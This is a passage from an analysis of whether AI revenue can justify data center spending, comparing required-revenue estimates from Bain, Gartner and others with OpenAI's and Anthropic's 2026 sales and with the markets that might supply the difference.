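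The capital charge formula comes close to his result. Nearly $9 trillion for 188 GW is about $48 billion per gigawatt, more than the $41 billion he gives for a site at today's prices. If equipment lasts six years, buildings last 20 years and the required return is 10%, a $48 billion site has a capital charge of $9.2 billion a year. That is close to the $9.4 billion per gigawatt you get by dividing half of $3.55 trillion among 188 GW.

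The other half of the revenue goes to operating costs, which at $9.4 billion per gigawatt are roughly five to nine times Sacks's estimate for electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh is therefore assuming a business with many costs besides power, closer to a full cloud company than to one that only rents out chips. If operating costs took two-thirds of revenue instead of half, the required revenue would rise to $5.38 trillion. If the equipment lasted three years instead of six, it would be $5.7 trillion. In the September version, the required revenue ranged from $2.29 trillion to $6.72 trillion, depending on the margins and returns assumed.

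Bain's $6 trillion a year comes to about $23 billion per gigawatt of the world's capacity in 2031, compared with $19 billion in the Columbia model. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's method, with his 50% margin and 10% return, a site costing $41 billion per gigawatt would need $23 billion if its chips lasted a little under three and a half years. A site costing $48 billion per gigawatt would need the same revenue if its chips lasted a little over four. Bain probably didn't have these lifetimes in mind, but they are plausible. Its $6 trillion is therefore roughly what a careful investor might ask for, provided that half of sales is the right share to set aside for operating costs.

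### Whose revenue each estimate counts

That share depends on whose sales are counted. A capital charge covers only what the owner of a data center has to recover, but Bain counts sales across the whole AI market, and much of that money goes to companies that own few chips or none. When customers pay an AI developer, only the part the developer spends on renting computing pays for a data center. The rest has to cover researchers, sales staff and any profit.

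For the 150 GW that Bain expects the world to add by 2030, owners would need $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, assuming equipment that lasts five years, a 10% return and Sacks's electricity costs. That is about a quarter of Bain's $6 trillion, and it falls within the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion that Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in. But those products could pay for the buildout only if almost all of customers' money went to data center owners, and AI developers need a share too. If half of it reached the owners, customers would have to spend about $3 trillion a year, or more than $4 trillion if chips lasted three years. Gartner expects much less than half to reach the owners.

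The same confusion led to a dispute over Sacks's own estimate. He calculated that a 1 GW site costing about $50 billion would support $25 billion to $30 billion a year in sales to businesses, and so would pay for itself in about two years. According to *AI Capex & Datacenters*, someone replied that those were gross sales, and that after all costs the site would earn only about 10% of its price each year, so payback would take closer to ten years. Sacks had compared the data center's cost with sales that were more than twice the going rent for a gigawatt, and part of those sales would go to other companies.

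Owners would do worse than the reply's ten-year figure suggests. A 10% yield on $50 billion is $5 billion a year, so after five years an owner would have received $25 billion but would need to replace about $33 billion of equipment.

Marin Ivezic, who runs the technology site PostQuantum.com, estimates in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (2026) that AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year in revenue to justify today's spending. Earning that much might require AI to produce the value of 25 million jobs or of 250 million, depending on how much of that value the companies keep and how much goes to their customers. The lower figure assumes that AI companies collect $100,000 per job, and the higher one assumes that competition cuts this to $10,000.

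The table lists the main estimates. Their dollar figures cover different periods and different companies' sales, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Estimate | Region | Required revenue | Period | Whose revenue | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2025 | World | $2 trillion | Yearly, by 2030 | The whole AI market | Capital spending ÷ 25% |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | World | $650 billion | Yearly, with no end date | The AI industry | 10% return on over $5 trillion |
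| Cahn, July 2026 | World | $1.5 trillion | Lifetime of one year's purchases | Companies selling AI products | Nvidia's sales × 4 |
| Ivezic, September 2026 | Not specified | $2.5 trillion | Yearly | AI companies | Revenue to justify today's spending |
| Bain, September 2026 | World | $6 trillion | Yearly, by 2031 | The whole AI market | Capital spending ÷ 25% |
| Gartner, October 2026 | World | $8.5 trillion | Total through 2030 | Data center owners | Spending, financing and a 12% return |
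| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | United States | $3.55 trillion | Yearly, once sites are running normally | Data center operators | 10% return, 50% margin, six-year equipment |
| Worked example, 150 GW | World | $1.5–1.6 trillion | Yearly | Data center owners | 10% return, five-year equipment, plus electricity |

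## How much AI revenue there is now

In the autumn of 2026, the two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together taking in about $131 billion a year. JPMorgan's estimate of the yearly revenue required, $650 billion, is the lowest of the estimates and about five times that amount. The $131 billion is the best current figure for AI revenue, because both companies sell little except AI and the figure can be checked against their recorded sales. But it leaves out everyone else who sells AI, and it is an annualized rate. Neither company has yet earned its share of it over a full year.

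### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic accounts for $81 billion of the total, as of October 31. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic takes what customers paid for usage over 28 days and what subscribers paid in one month, and scales each up to a year. A customer that spent $1 million on usage in those 28 days therefore counts as about $13 million a year, even if it stops buying in November. Anthropic warns that outsiders haven't verified the data and that its actual revenue may differ materially.

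OpenAI accounts for the other $50 billion, as of the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage.

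Annualized revenue figures can be badly wrong. On September 29, the day Bain published its estimate, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, attributes the lower figure to what OpenAI had told investors. The $20 billion difference was as large as OpenAI's annualized revenue the previous November.

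Recorded revenue, the sales a company has entered in its accounts for a period, supports the lower number. OpenAI recorded $10 billion from July to September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is an average annual rate of $40 billion. If sales grew steadily at nearly 50% a quarter, the annual rate would have been about $49 billion by the end of September. To reach $70 billion, it would have had to jump in the last few weeks.

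Anthropic's recorded revenue is public because the company sold shares on the stock market in November. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator before the sale, added third-quarter results. Revenue that quarter was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

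| Company | Recorded, July–September 2026 | Recorded a year earlier | 2026 quarter × 4 | Latest annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $68 billion | $81 billion (October 31) |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | about $3.5 billion | $40 billion | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Both | $27.0 billion | about $4.9 billion | $108 billion | $131 billion |

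The annualized figures are higher mainly because they are more recent and sales have been rising. But readers who treat them as a year's revenue will overestimate it by a lot. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it earns at October's rate through December, it will record about $53 billion for the year, roughly two-thirds of the annualized $81 billion.

Companies can also count the same sale in two ways. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a partner's cloud and the partner keeps $20, the developer's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argued in June that Anthropic's accounting inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that report net revenue. The $131 billion may therefore combine gross and net revenue.

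### How much of the revenue is profit

OpenAI's operating loss in the September quarter was larger than its revenue. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) gives the loss as about $10.9 billion, and Landymore gives $13.5 billion. Based on the smaller figure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of sales, down from $2.60 in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, which show that OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and earned $13.07 billion.

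Investors cover the difference. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, though a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The third-quarter costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. They also included $5 billion for computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under long contracts. A developer that underestimates demand can lose money because it has to rent extra computing at these higher prices.

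Anthropic's accounts also show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was non-cash, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic had to revalue notes it had issued to investors because its shares had become more valuable. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The operating result is more useful than the net loss for judging whether customers are paying for the computing.

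That result depends on sales continuing to grow, because Anthropic has promised to buy so much. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and the infrastructure to support it. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, which is 87% of a year's revenue at October's rate. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require it to pay even if it uses less computing than it ordered.

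### Why the companies' sales can't be added together

Much of what customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI also counts as another company's revenue. Suppose a law firm pays an AI developer $100. The developer pays a cloud company $60 of that to run its models, and the cloud company spends $30 of the $60 on Nvidia chips.

$100 + $60 + $30 = $190

All three sellers report their sales correctly, and the total is $190. But the law firm paid only $100, and the other two payments came out of that $100. To avoid double counting, an analyst can count only what the final customer pays, or only what each company keeps after paying the next one ($40, $30 and $30). Either method gives $100.

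The $30 for chips shouldn't count as AI revenue in any case, because it is capital spending.

In practice the overlap can be larger than in this example, because a developer may pay its suppliers more than its customers pay it. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025, or nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, while OpenAI's revenue from all its customers was $13.07 billion. If dasTECHNO's figure is right, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter of 2026, as much as OpenAI's entire recorded revenue for the quarter. Adding that payment to OpenAI's revenue would then count $10 billion of customers' money as $20 billion of AI revenue.

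Anthropic's commitments will increase the overlap. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, equal to about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog. When Google delivers that computing, the same activity will count toward both companies' revenue.

### What the hyperscalers earn from AI

A full count of AI revenue has to include the AI that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet sell directly to many other customers. Their reported cloud revenue for the September quarter was equivalent to $562 billion a year. But that figure also includes storage, databases and, in Microsoft's case, office software, as well as an unspecified amount paid by AI developers. Oracle's $67 billion of revenue in the year to May 2026 is a similar mixture. Meta doesn't report how much of its advertising revenue is due to AI.

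Tunguz put the hyperscalers' direct AI revenue at $35 billion a year in March 2026, taking the number from the technology analysis site Asymco. That figure was probably too low by autumn, given how much OpenAI was paying Microsoft.

The growth of the cloud businesses gives a more generous estimate. In the September quarter the three companies' cloud revenue was about $43 billion higher than a year earlier, by the growth rates in their results:

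| Company | Rise in quarterly cloud revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | $15.6 billion |
| Microsoft | $14.8 billion |
| Amazon | $12.9 billion |

That is $173 billion over a full year. Some of it would have come without AI, because ordinary cloud computing was growing before ChatGPT.

### A low and a high total

The low total is the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic recorded in the September quarter, multiplied by four. It includes almost no double counting between developers and cloud companies, but it leaves out AI sold by anyone else.

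The high total uses the two developers' latest annualized revenue and counts all of the past year's cloud growth as AI revenue. It also adds Tunguz's $35 billion to represent the AI revenue the hyperscalers had before that growth. This counts some sales twice, including everything OpenAI pays Microsoft.

| Billions of dollars a year | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68 | 81 |
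| OpenAI | 40 | 50 |
| Hyperscalers' direct AI revenue, March 2026 | not counted | 35 |
| Cloud growth over the past year | not counted | 173 |
| Total | 108 | 339 |
| Share of $6 trillion | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Share of $1.8 trillion | 6% | 19% |

The high total omits Chinese developers, neoclouds, Oracle and the extra advertising revenue that AI brings Google and Meta, so it isn't a strict maximum. But counting all of Oracle's sales as AI would raise it only to about $406 billion, still less than 7% of Bain's $6 trillion. Final customers probably pay an amount much closer to the low total for AI, since so much of the difference between the two columns is ordinary cloud revenue or money that has already passed through a developer's accounts.

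### How large the shortfall is today

Subtracting these totals from $6 trillion leaves $5.7 trillion to $5.9 trillion. The $6 trillion is tied to Bain's spending forecast for 2031, so the difference is not today's shortfall.

If AI sales stopped growing now and data center construction continued as Bain forecasts, the revenue gap in 2031 would be well over $5 trillion. Bain's estimate of the gap is smaller because Bain assumes annual sales will grow to between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion by then.

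Whether the industry is short of revenue now depends on how much its existing equipment has to earn. Applying Bain's 25% ratio to the hyperscalers' 2026 spending would give a shortfall of $2.8 trillion to $3.0 trillion, but the ratio works badly in a year of fast growth.

The capital charge gives a very different answer. Suppose everything the hyperscalers have spent since 2024 beyond their 2022 level of $155 billion a year was for AI. That is about $300 billion for 2024 and 2025 together, and $625 billion for 2026. With five-year equipment and a 10% return, a data center has to earn about 21.5% of its cost each year before running costs:

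$925 billion × 0.215 = about $199 billion a year

Equipment from 2024 and 2025 accounts for only about $65 billion of this. The hyperscalers' AI revenue is somewhere between Tunguz's $35 billion and the $208 billion in the high total. At the higher figure, they can already cover the charge on everything they will have bought by the end of 2026, although electricity would cost another $20 billion to $45 billion. At the lower figure, they are about $164 billion a year short. They are probably short by tens of billions of dollars, or perhaps somewhat over $100 billion. Some of the equipment isn't running yet.

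This estimate is rough. It understates Meta's returns because it counts the company's equipment toward the cost but not its extra advertising toward the revenue. But it overstates revenue from end customers, because the cloud companies' sales include money that OpenAI raised from investors. A hyperscaler can therefore cover its costs while end customers are still paying too little.

Today's shortfall is therefore far smaller than the one Bain projects for 2031, and a year or two of good sales could remove it.

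### How fast revenue would have to grow

Todd's count of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 is a convenient starting point because that date is almost exactly five years before the middle of 2031. The count is also still plausible after the correction to OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, which leaves $35 billion for OpenAI. That is between OpenAI's annual rates of about $27 billion in the second quarter and $40 billion in the third.

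Reaching $6 trillion from there takes growth of about 2.27 times a year. Reaching the $1.8 trillion that Bain expects at most from existing kinds of products takes less. The yearly growth is the fifth root of the target divided by the starting point:

($1.8 trillion ÷ $100 billion)^(1/5) = 18^(1/5) = 1.78

The table applies the same calculation to the low and high totals, again allowing five years.

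| Starting point | To reach $1.8 trillion | To reach $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers in July, $100 billion | 18-fold, or 1.8 times a year | 60-fold, or 2.3 times a year |
| Low total, $108 billion | 17-fold, or 1.8 times a year | 56-fold, or 2.2 times a year |
| High total, $339 billion | 5-fold, or 1.4 times a year | 18-fold, or 1.8 times a year |

The first two rows overstate the growth the industry needs because they leave out every other seller of AI. The high total understates it because it includes a good deal of non-AI revenue. The industry as a whole probably has to roughly double its sales every year to reach $6 trillion.

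It has recently done much better than that. The two developers' recorded revenue in the September quarter was more than five times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

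Growth is slowing but still fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Mowshowitz attributes this to a weak period for Anthropic's models and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up. It picked up in October, when Anthropic added $10 billion of annualized revenue, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). OpenAI had stopped growing by then.

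Some of these swings probably come from customers moving between the two companies, so the combined figure is a better guide than either one. It rose from $100 billion in July to $131 billion at the end of October, if OpenAI was already at $50 billion by then. At that pace it would nearly triple in a year, which is still faster than the 2.3-fold annual growth the two would need if they had to reach $6 trillion by themselves. But it would still be well short of Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of December.

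Anthropic's existing customers have driven much of its growth, and they can't keep increasing their spending at this rate. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, Rijo reports, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A business that went from $1 million to $9 million would be spending $81 million after another year like that. More than 11,900 customers have each spent at least $100,000 over the past 12 months, but only about 250 have spent $10 million. Most of them could spend more, but few could increase their spending ninefold again.

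The required growth also gets larger in dollars each year. If the two developers' revenue grew 2.27 times a year, it would reach $227 billion in mid-2027, $515 billion in 2028, $1.2 trillion in 2029 and $2.6 trillion in 2030. They would then have to add $3.4 trillion in the final year, compared with about $88 billion in the year to September 2026, the most successful in the industry's history.

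## Whether existing uses and new markets could supply the revenue

Sales can grow that fast only if customers find trillions of dollars' worth of AI to buy. Bain lists six places where the money might come from by 2031. The table combines the figures that Dina and 金融界 give for them, in billions of dollars a year. (A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or factory.)

| Source of revenue in 2031 | Low | High |
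|---|---|---|
| Consumer AI: subscriptions and advertising | 200 | 400 |
| Enterprise AI: software development, sales, marketing, customer service, IT | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | 100 | 200 |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and other industrial automation | 400 | 400 |
| Simulations, digital twins and robots | 900 | 900 |
| Total with an identified market | 2,600 | 3,300 |
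| Left for products that don't exist yet | 3,400 | 2,700 |

Bain puts the last row at about $3 trillion, near the middle of the range. That figure is the amount still needed to reach $6 trillion, and the accounts of the chapter give no prices or customer numbers behind it. Between 45% and 57% of the required revenue therefore has no identified market. Kobie (2026), in *Here's how AI could pay for itself*, puts the "as yet unknown" applications at $4 trillion, which is too high because it includes the advertising, vehicles and robots that Bain does name. Josh Marshall at Talking Points Memo joked that the existing uses in Bain's chart could be labeled "real" and everything else "other stuff", which is a little unfair because the second group includes robotaxis, which already carry paying passengers.

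### Consumers and advertisers

Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and about 3.5 billion people used its apps every day, which works out to $57 a person. If 2 billion people used chatbots and each brought in the same amount, advertising would earn $114 billion a year. Adding 400 million subscriptions at $20 a month would bring in $96 billion more, for a total of $210 billion, just above the bottom of Bain's range for consumer AI. Netflix has about 325 million subscribers, so the low end looks reachable by 2031, but the high end would take roughly twice as many users or twice as much money from each.

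Two of Bain's estimates, consumer AI and chatbots that replace web search, include advertising, so some revenue could be counted twice. For example, a hotel chain's payment for an ad inside a chatbot would fit both. The press accounts don't explain how Bain separates them. If the whole search estimate were a double count, removing it would leave $2.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion in identified markets. The error would equal at most 3% of the $6 trillion.

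More importantly, advertisers may already be spending much of this money on search. Google's search ads brought in about $225 billion in 2025, and Bain's estimate of $100 billion to $200 billion is roughly 44% to 89% of that. If Google turned its search engine into a chatbot, most of the estimate could come true without advertisers spending more. Marshall, who says he knows a little about online advertising, found the search estimate laughable.

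Bain may also have left out growth in digital advertising, which its list doesn't clearly cover. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* forecasts roughly $400 billion of extra digital advertising, because advertisers will raise their budgets as AI helps them target ads and measure the results better. The world spends somewhat over $1 trillion a year on advertising, so $400 billion more would be a very large increase.

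The bank adds about $500 billion of extra cloud revenue and more than $200 billion of AI subscriptions, bringing its total to over $1.1 trillion. That is close to the low end of what Bain expects from existing uses, but the two estimates agree less than the totals suggest, because the bank double-counts subscription revenue that goes on to pay for cloud computing.

### What businesses will pay

Enterprise AI is the largest market Bain identifies, and much of its revenue would have to come out of payrolls. The world's software budget, about $650 billion by Grady's figure, is too small to supply the $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion that Bain estimates. Workers earn roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. Bain's estimate for enterprise AI is about 2% of that, and the full $6 trillion would be 10%. In the introduction to Bain's report, Crawford writes that operating costs are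 already moving "from headcount to token spend".

Programming, the best-selling use of AI today, can't supply the whole amount. If each of the world's roughly 30 million professional programmers used $10,000 worth of AI a year, the total would be $300 billion. Sales, marketing, customer service and IT departments would have to buy at least two or three times as much as the programmers.

Businesses have adopted AI gradually so far. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. If every business used AI and spent as much as current users do, sales would quadruple. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $108 billion a year in the September quarter, so their combined revenue would rise to $432 billion. To reach Bain's range,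 each business would then have to spend 2.3 to 3.2 times as much as current users do. The required increase is smaller once other AI companies' sales are counted. But the businesses that haven't started using AI include many restaurants, builders and hairdressers, which will probably never spend as much on it as software companies do.

The benefits are also slow to reach profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. A company may keep buying AI for a year or two without any effect on its profit because it is experimenting or because its rivals are buying. It may also be benefiting from AI but, because of competition, passing the gains on to customers as lower prices. Still, AI sales could hardly grow tenfold if most buyers continued to see no effect on their profits.

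Programming shows that AI use can grow faster than the output it produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, programmers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release takes more than twice the activity. AI companies that charge by the token are paid for that activity, but their customers care about the software and could decide to spend less. The gap between activity and releases might also close as companies learn to test and release code faster, as the productivity J-curve would predict.

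AI's abilities have improved much faster than companies' profits. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This improvement is the best reason to think Bain's estimate for enterprise AI could be too low, especially since Bain published it six weeks before the newest result. An agent that fails on more than half of its projects still needs someone to check its work, but if agents keep improving at this rate, the checking may soon take much less time.

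AI companies may not be able to charge what freelancers did for the same work. The projects in the index were worth about $600 each on average when freelancers did them, but a client who can get the same result from several AI companies will pay something closer to the cost of the computing. The index therefore measures how much paid work AI could take over, but the revenue from that work depends on competition between AI companies.

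Some of that competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A customer who can wait a few months can therefore get today's best performance without paying the developer that reached it first.

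Cheap open-weight models would reduce AI developers' revenue more than data centers' revenue, because these models need chips too. A law firm might pay an AI developer $100, of which $60 goes to a cloud company. If cheap models force the developer to cut its own share from $40 to $10, the firm pays $70 and the cloud company still gets $60. The same 30% cut across all of Bain's existing uses would reduce revenue to between $840 billion and $1.3 trillion for the same amount of computing. The industry would be further from $6 trillion, but the data centers would be no worse off, and lower prices would attract more use.

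So far, many businesses have evidently thought the newest model worth paying for, perhaps because a small difference in reliability saves a lot of checking. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year when free alternatives were never very far behind. Businesses may care less about having the newest model once older ones are good enough for most of their work.

### Vehicles, robots and factories

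Bain expects $400 billion from what it calls "autonomous everything". According to 金融界, the money would come from running equipment for more of the day and lower training and operating costs, as well as from robotaxis, automated freight and self-driving cars sold to consumers.

Robotaxis are the part that people can already buy. Alphabet's Waymo said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year. At an assumed $20 a ride, a million rides a week would bring in about $1 billion a year, or 0.25% of Bain's $400 billion estimate. Selling self-driving software to car buyers could bring in more, but at $10,000 a vehicle, reaching $400 billion would take 40 million sales a year, nearly half of all new vehicles sold worldwide.

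In *Physical AI, part 3*, a Bank of America Institute report, Cook and Huskey (2026) expect robotaxis, autonomous trucks and drone networks to reach the market faster as hardware gets cheaper and regulation matures. They describe these markets as "multi-billion-dollar", which is compatible with Bain's estimate but also with a figure a hundred times smaller.

Bain's own figures for factories are modest. In *Nearly half of industrial automation revenue to rely on AI by 2030* (2026), Bain & Company forecasts that AI will add nearly $70 billion to the industrial automation market over five years. It gives this as 22% growth, which implies a present market of about $320 billion. If all $70 billion belongs to "autonomous everything", vehicles and drones would have to supply the other $330 billion in that category.

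Even if robotaxis succeed, a dollar of their fares would support less data-center spending than a dollar of cloud sales. A self-driving car does most of its computing on chips in the car, and companies use data centers to train the software and simulate traffic. Fares also have to pay for the vehicle, its electricity, cleaning and repairs. Bain's 25% ratio comes from cloud companies, which spend their capital mainly on data centers, while a robotaxi company spends much of its capital on cars.

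For its $900 billion from "physical AI", Bain assumes that simulations, digital twins and robots cut research and manufacturing costs by 10% in industries such as cars, electronics, semiconductors, aerospace and defense, through higher yields (fewer defective products) and new factories that reach full output sooner. That would mean those industries spend about $9 trillion a year on research and manufacturing, which is plausible for their size. But then the $900 billion is the whole saving, and a carmaker that saves $100 million won't pay $100 million for the software that saved it. If AI companies could charge for a third of the saving, their revenue would be $300 billion, and if they could charge for half, it would be $450 billion.

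The cut itself is believable. Bain & Company's *technology is radically reshaping auto economics* describes an April 2025 survey of 300 auto industry managers, most of whom expected new technologies to bring efficiency gains of 10% within three years and 30% within five. The question covered all new technologies, not just AI, and managers' expectations are weak evidence of what will happen. According to the brief, carmakers have always had to cut costs. In an industry like that, much of any saving tends to go to car buyers.

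Bain's 2025 edition avoided this problem by assuming that companies would reinvest whatever AI saved them, as IT Brief New Zealand reported.

In a separate September study of corporate profits, Bain estimated that companies will keep about $1.1 trillion in new profits from AI productivity gains by 2035, after consumers have benefited from better or cheaper products. Enterprise AI and physical AI, which earn revenue mainly by making existing work cheaper, are together projected to bring in $1.9 trillion to $2.3 trillion in 2031. If the $1.1 trillion is a yearly figure, AI providers would be collecting about twice as much from productivity as all companies keep, and four years sooner. A supplier with no serious competitors might be able to collect that much, but AI companies have many competitors.

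Estimates of how widely manufacturers use physical AI depend on what counts as use. *Issue 117* (2026) of the manufacturing newsletter Breaking the Bottleneck reports a survey of 1,678 senior executives by the consultancy Capgemini, which found that 79% of organizations were engaging with the technology "in some form". That could mean a pilot project or a few meetings. The issue also describes an AI agent that saves the German manufacturer Bosch €850,000 (about $1 million) per plant. If that is a yearly saving, saving $900 billion a year would take about 900,000 such plants, although a factory could use many agents and robots at once.

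Humanoid robots are further from the market. They attracted about $2.5 billion of venture capital in 2024, but Bain & Company (2025) judged that most deployments were at an early stage and relied heavily on human supervision. Demand could be strong, since working-age populations in some advanced economies may shrink by up to 25%, according to the same article. But a robot that needs a person to watch it does little to relieve a labor shortage, and factories usually test new machines for years before buying them in large numbers.

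If AI companies collect a third to half of the physical AI savings, and search brings in anywhere from nothing to the full $200 billion estimated, the identified markets total $1.9 trillion to $2.9 trillion. That total still includes all of Bain's $400 billion for vehicles and automation. Products that don't exist yet would have to supply the remaining $3.1 trillion to $4.1 trillion, or just over half to about two-thirds of the requirement.

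### Products that do not exist yet

Bain's examples of new products are rare-disease drugs that are too expensive to develop today, mental health support at any hour, materials for better batteries and chips, and automated research in fields from neuroscience to fusion energy. People would want all of these, but earning $3 trillion a year from them by 2031 would be difficult.

New drugs found with AI can take years to bring in revenue. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. Insilico used AI to find the drug, a treatment for lung scarring, and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico's announcement, so patients could buy it in late 2029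 or 2030. Ofev, the leading drug for the disease, sells roughly $4 billion a year. If rentosertib sold as much by 2031, it would supply a little over 0.1% of the $3 trillion.

Most drugs that AI discovers from now on will still be in trials in 2031, so until then drug companies would pay AI companies mainly out of their research budgets. Those budgets total roughly $300 billion a year, much of it spent on trials, and if a tenth went to AI, that would be $30 billion. Even the world's spending on medicines, about $1.7 trillion a year, is little more than half of the revenue that Bain's estimate requires from new products. Mental health support looks smaller still, because 金融界 puts the unmet demand at billions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions.

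The best argument that new products could supply the missing trillions in revenue is historical. Marshall observes that nobody in 1995 could have imagined all the wealth people would create with the internet. An estimate based on the internet's uses at the time would have left out search advertising, social networks and streaming, so Bain's inability to name the new AI products is weak evidence that they won't appear.

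But the internet also shows how slowly unforeseen products can turn into sales. In 2000, five years after Marshall's starting point, Amazon sold $2.8 billion of goods and Google earned $19 million. Facebook did not exist, and the iPhone was seven years away. Bain estimates that the internet shifted $1.4 trillion of profits over 20 years. Its AI estimate requires about $3 trillion a year in revenue from unknown products within five years.

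AI has grown much faster than the internet companies did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years later OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $131 billion a year. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, barely existed as a business at the start of 2025 and have since driven much of Anthropic's growth. An analyst listing AI markets in 2022 would probably have missed them. If one comparable product appeared every year and each grew as fast, $500 billion from unknown products by 2031 would be easy to believe. Reaching $3 trillion would require several of them to become larger than any software business has ever been.

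Bain's profit study also forecasts $2.2 trillion of new profits by 2035 from established companies' innovations and new kinds of AI products. If margins are 10% to 20%, those profits would require sales of $11 trillion to $22 trillion, and $3 trillion for AI companies would be 14% to 27% of those sales. That share is high but possible, so the two Bain reports can be reconciled if the innovation arrives about four years before 2035.

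### An extra percentage point of world growth

Kobie quotes Bain's analysts as saying that sustainable funding will require "adding approximately 1% to the annual global GDP growth rate". Literally, this could mean raising growth from 3% to 3.03%, which would add only about $0.2 trillion a year by 2031. 金融界 describes the increase as a full percentage point, from 3% to 4%, which is the only reading that fits the $6 trillion.

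World GDP is now about $120 trillion, on the International Monetary Fund's figures. The extra output in 2031 is the difference between five years of growth at 4% and five years at 3%:

$120 trillion × (1.04⁵ − 1.03⁵) = $6.9 trillion

Adding exactly $6 trillion would take slightly less, about 0.9 of a percentage point a year. But the match holds only if all AI revenue has to come from extra output.

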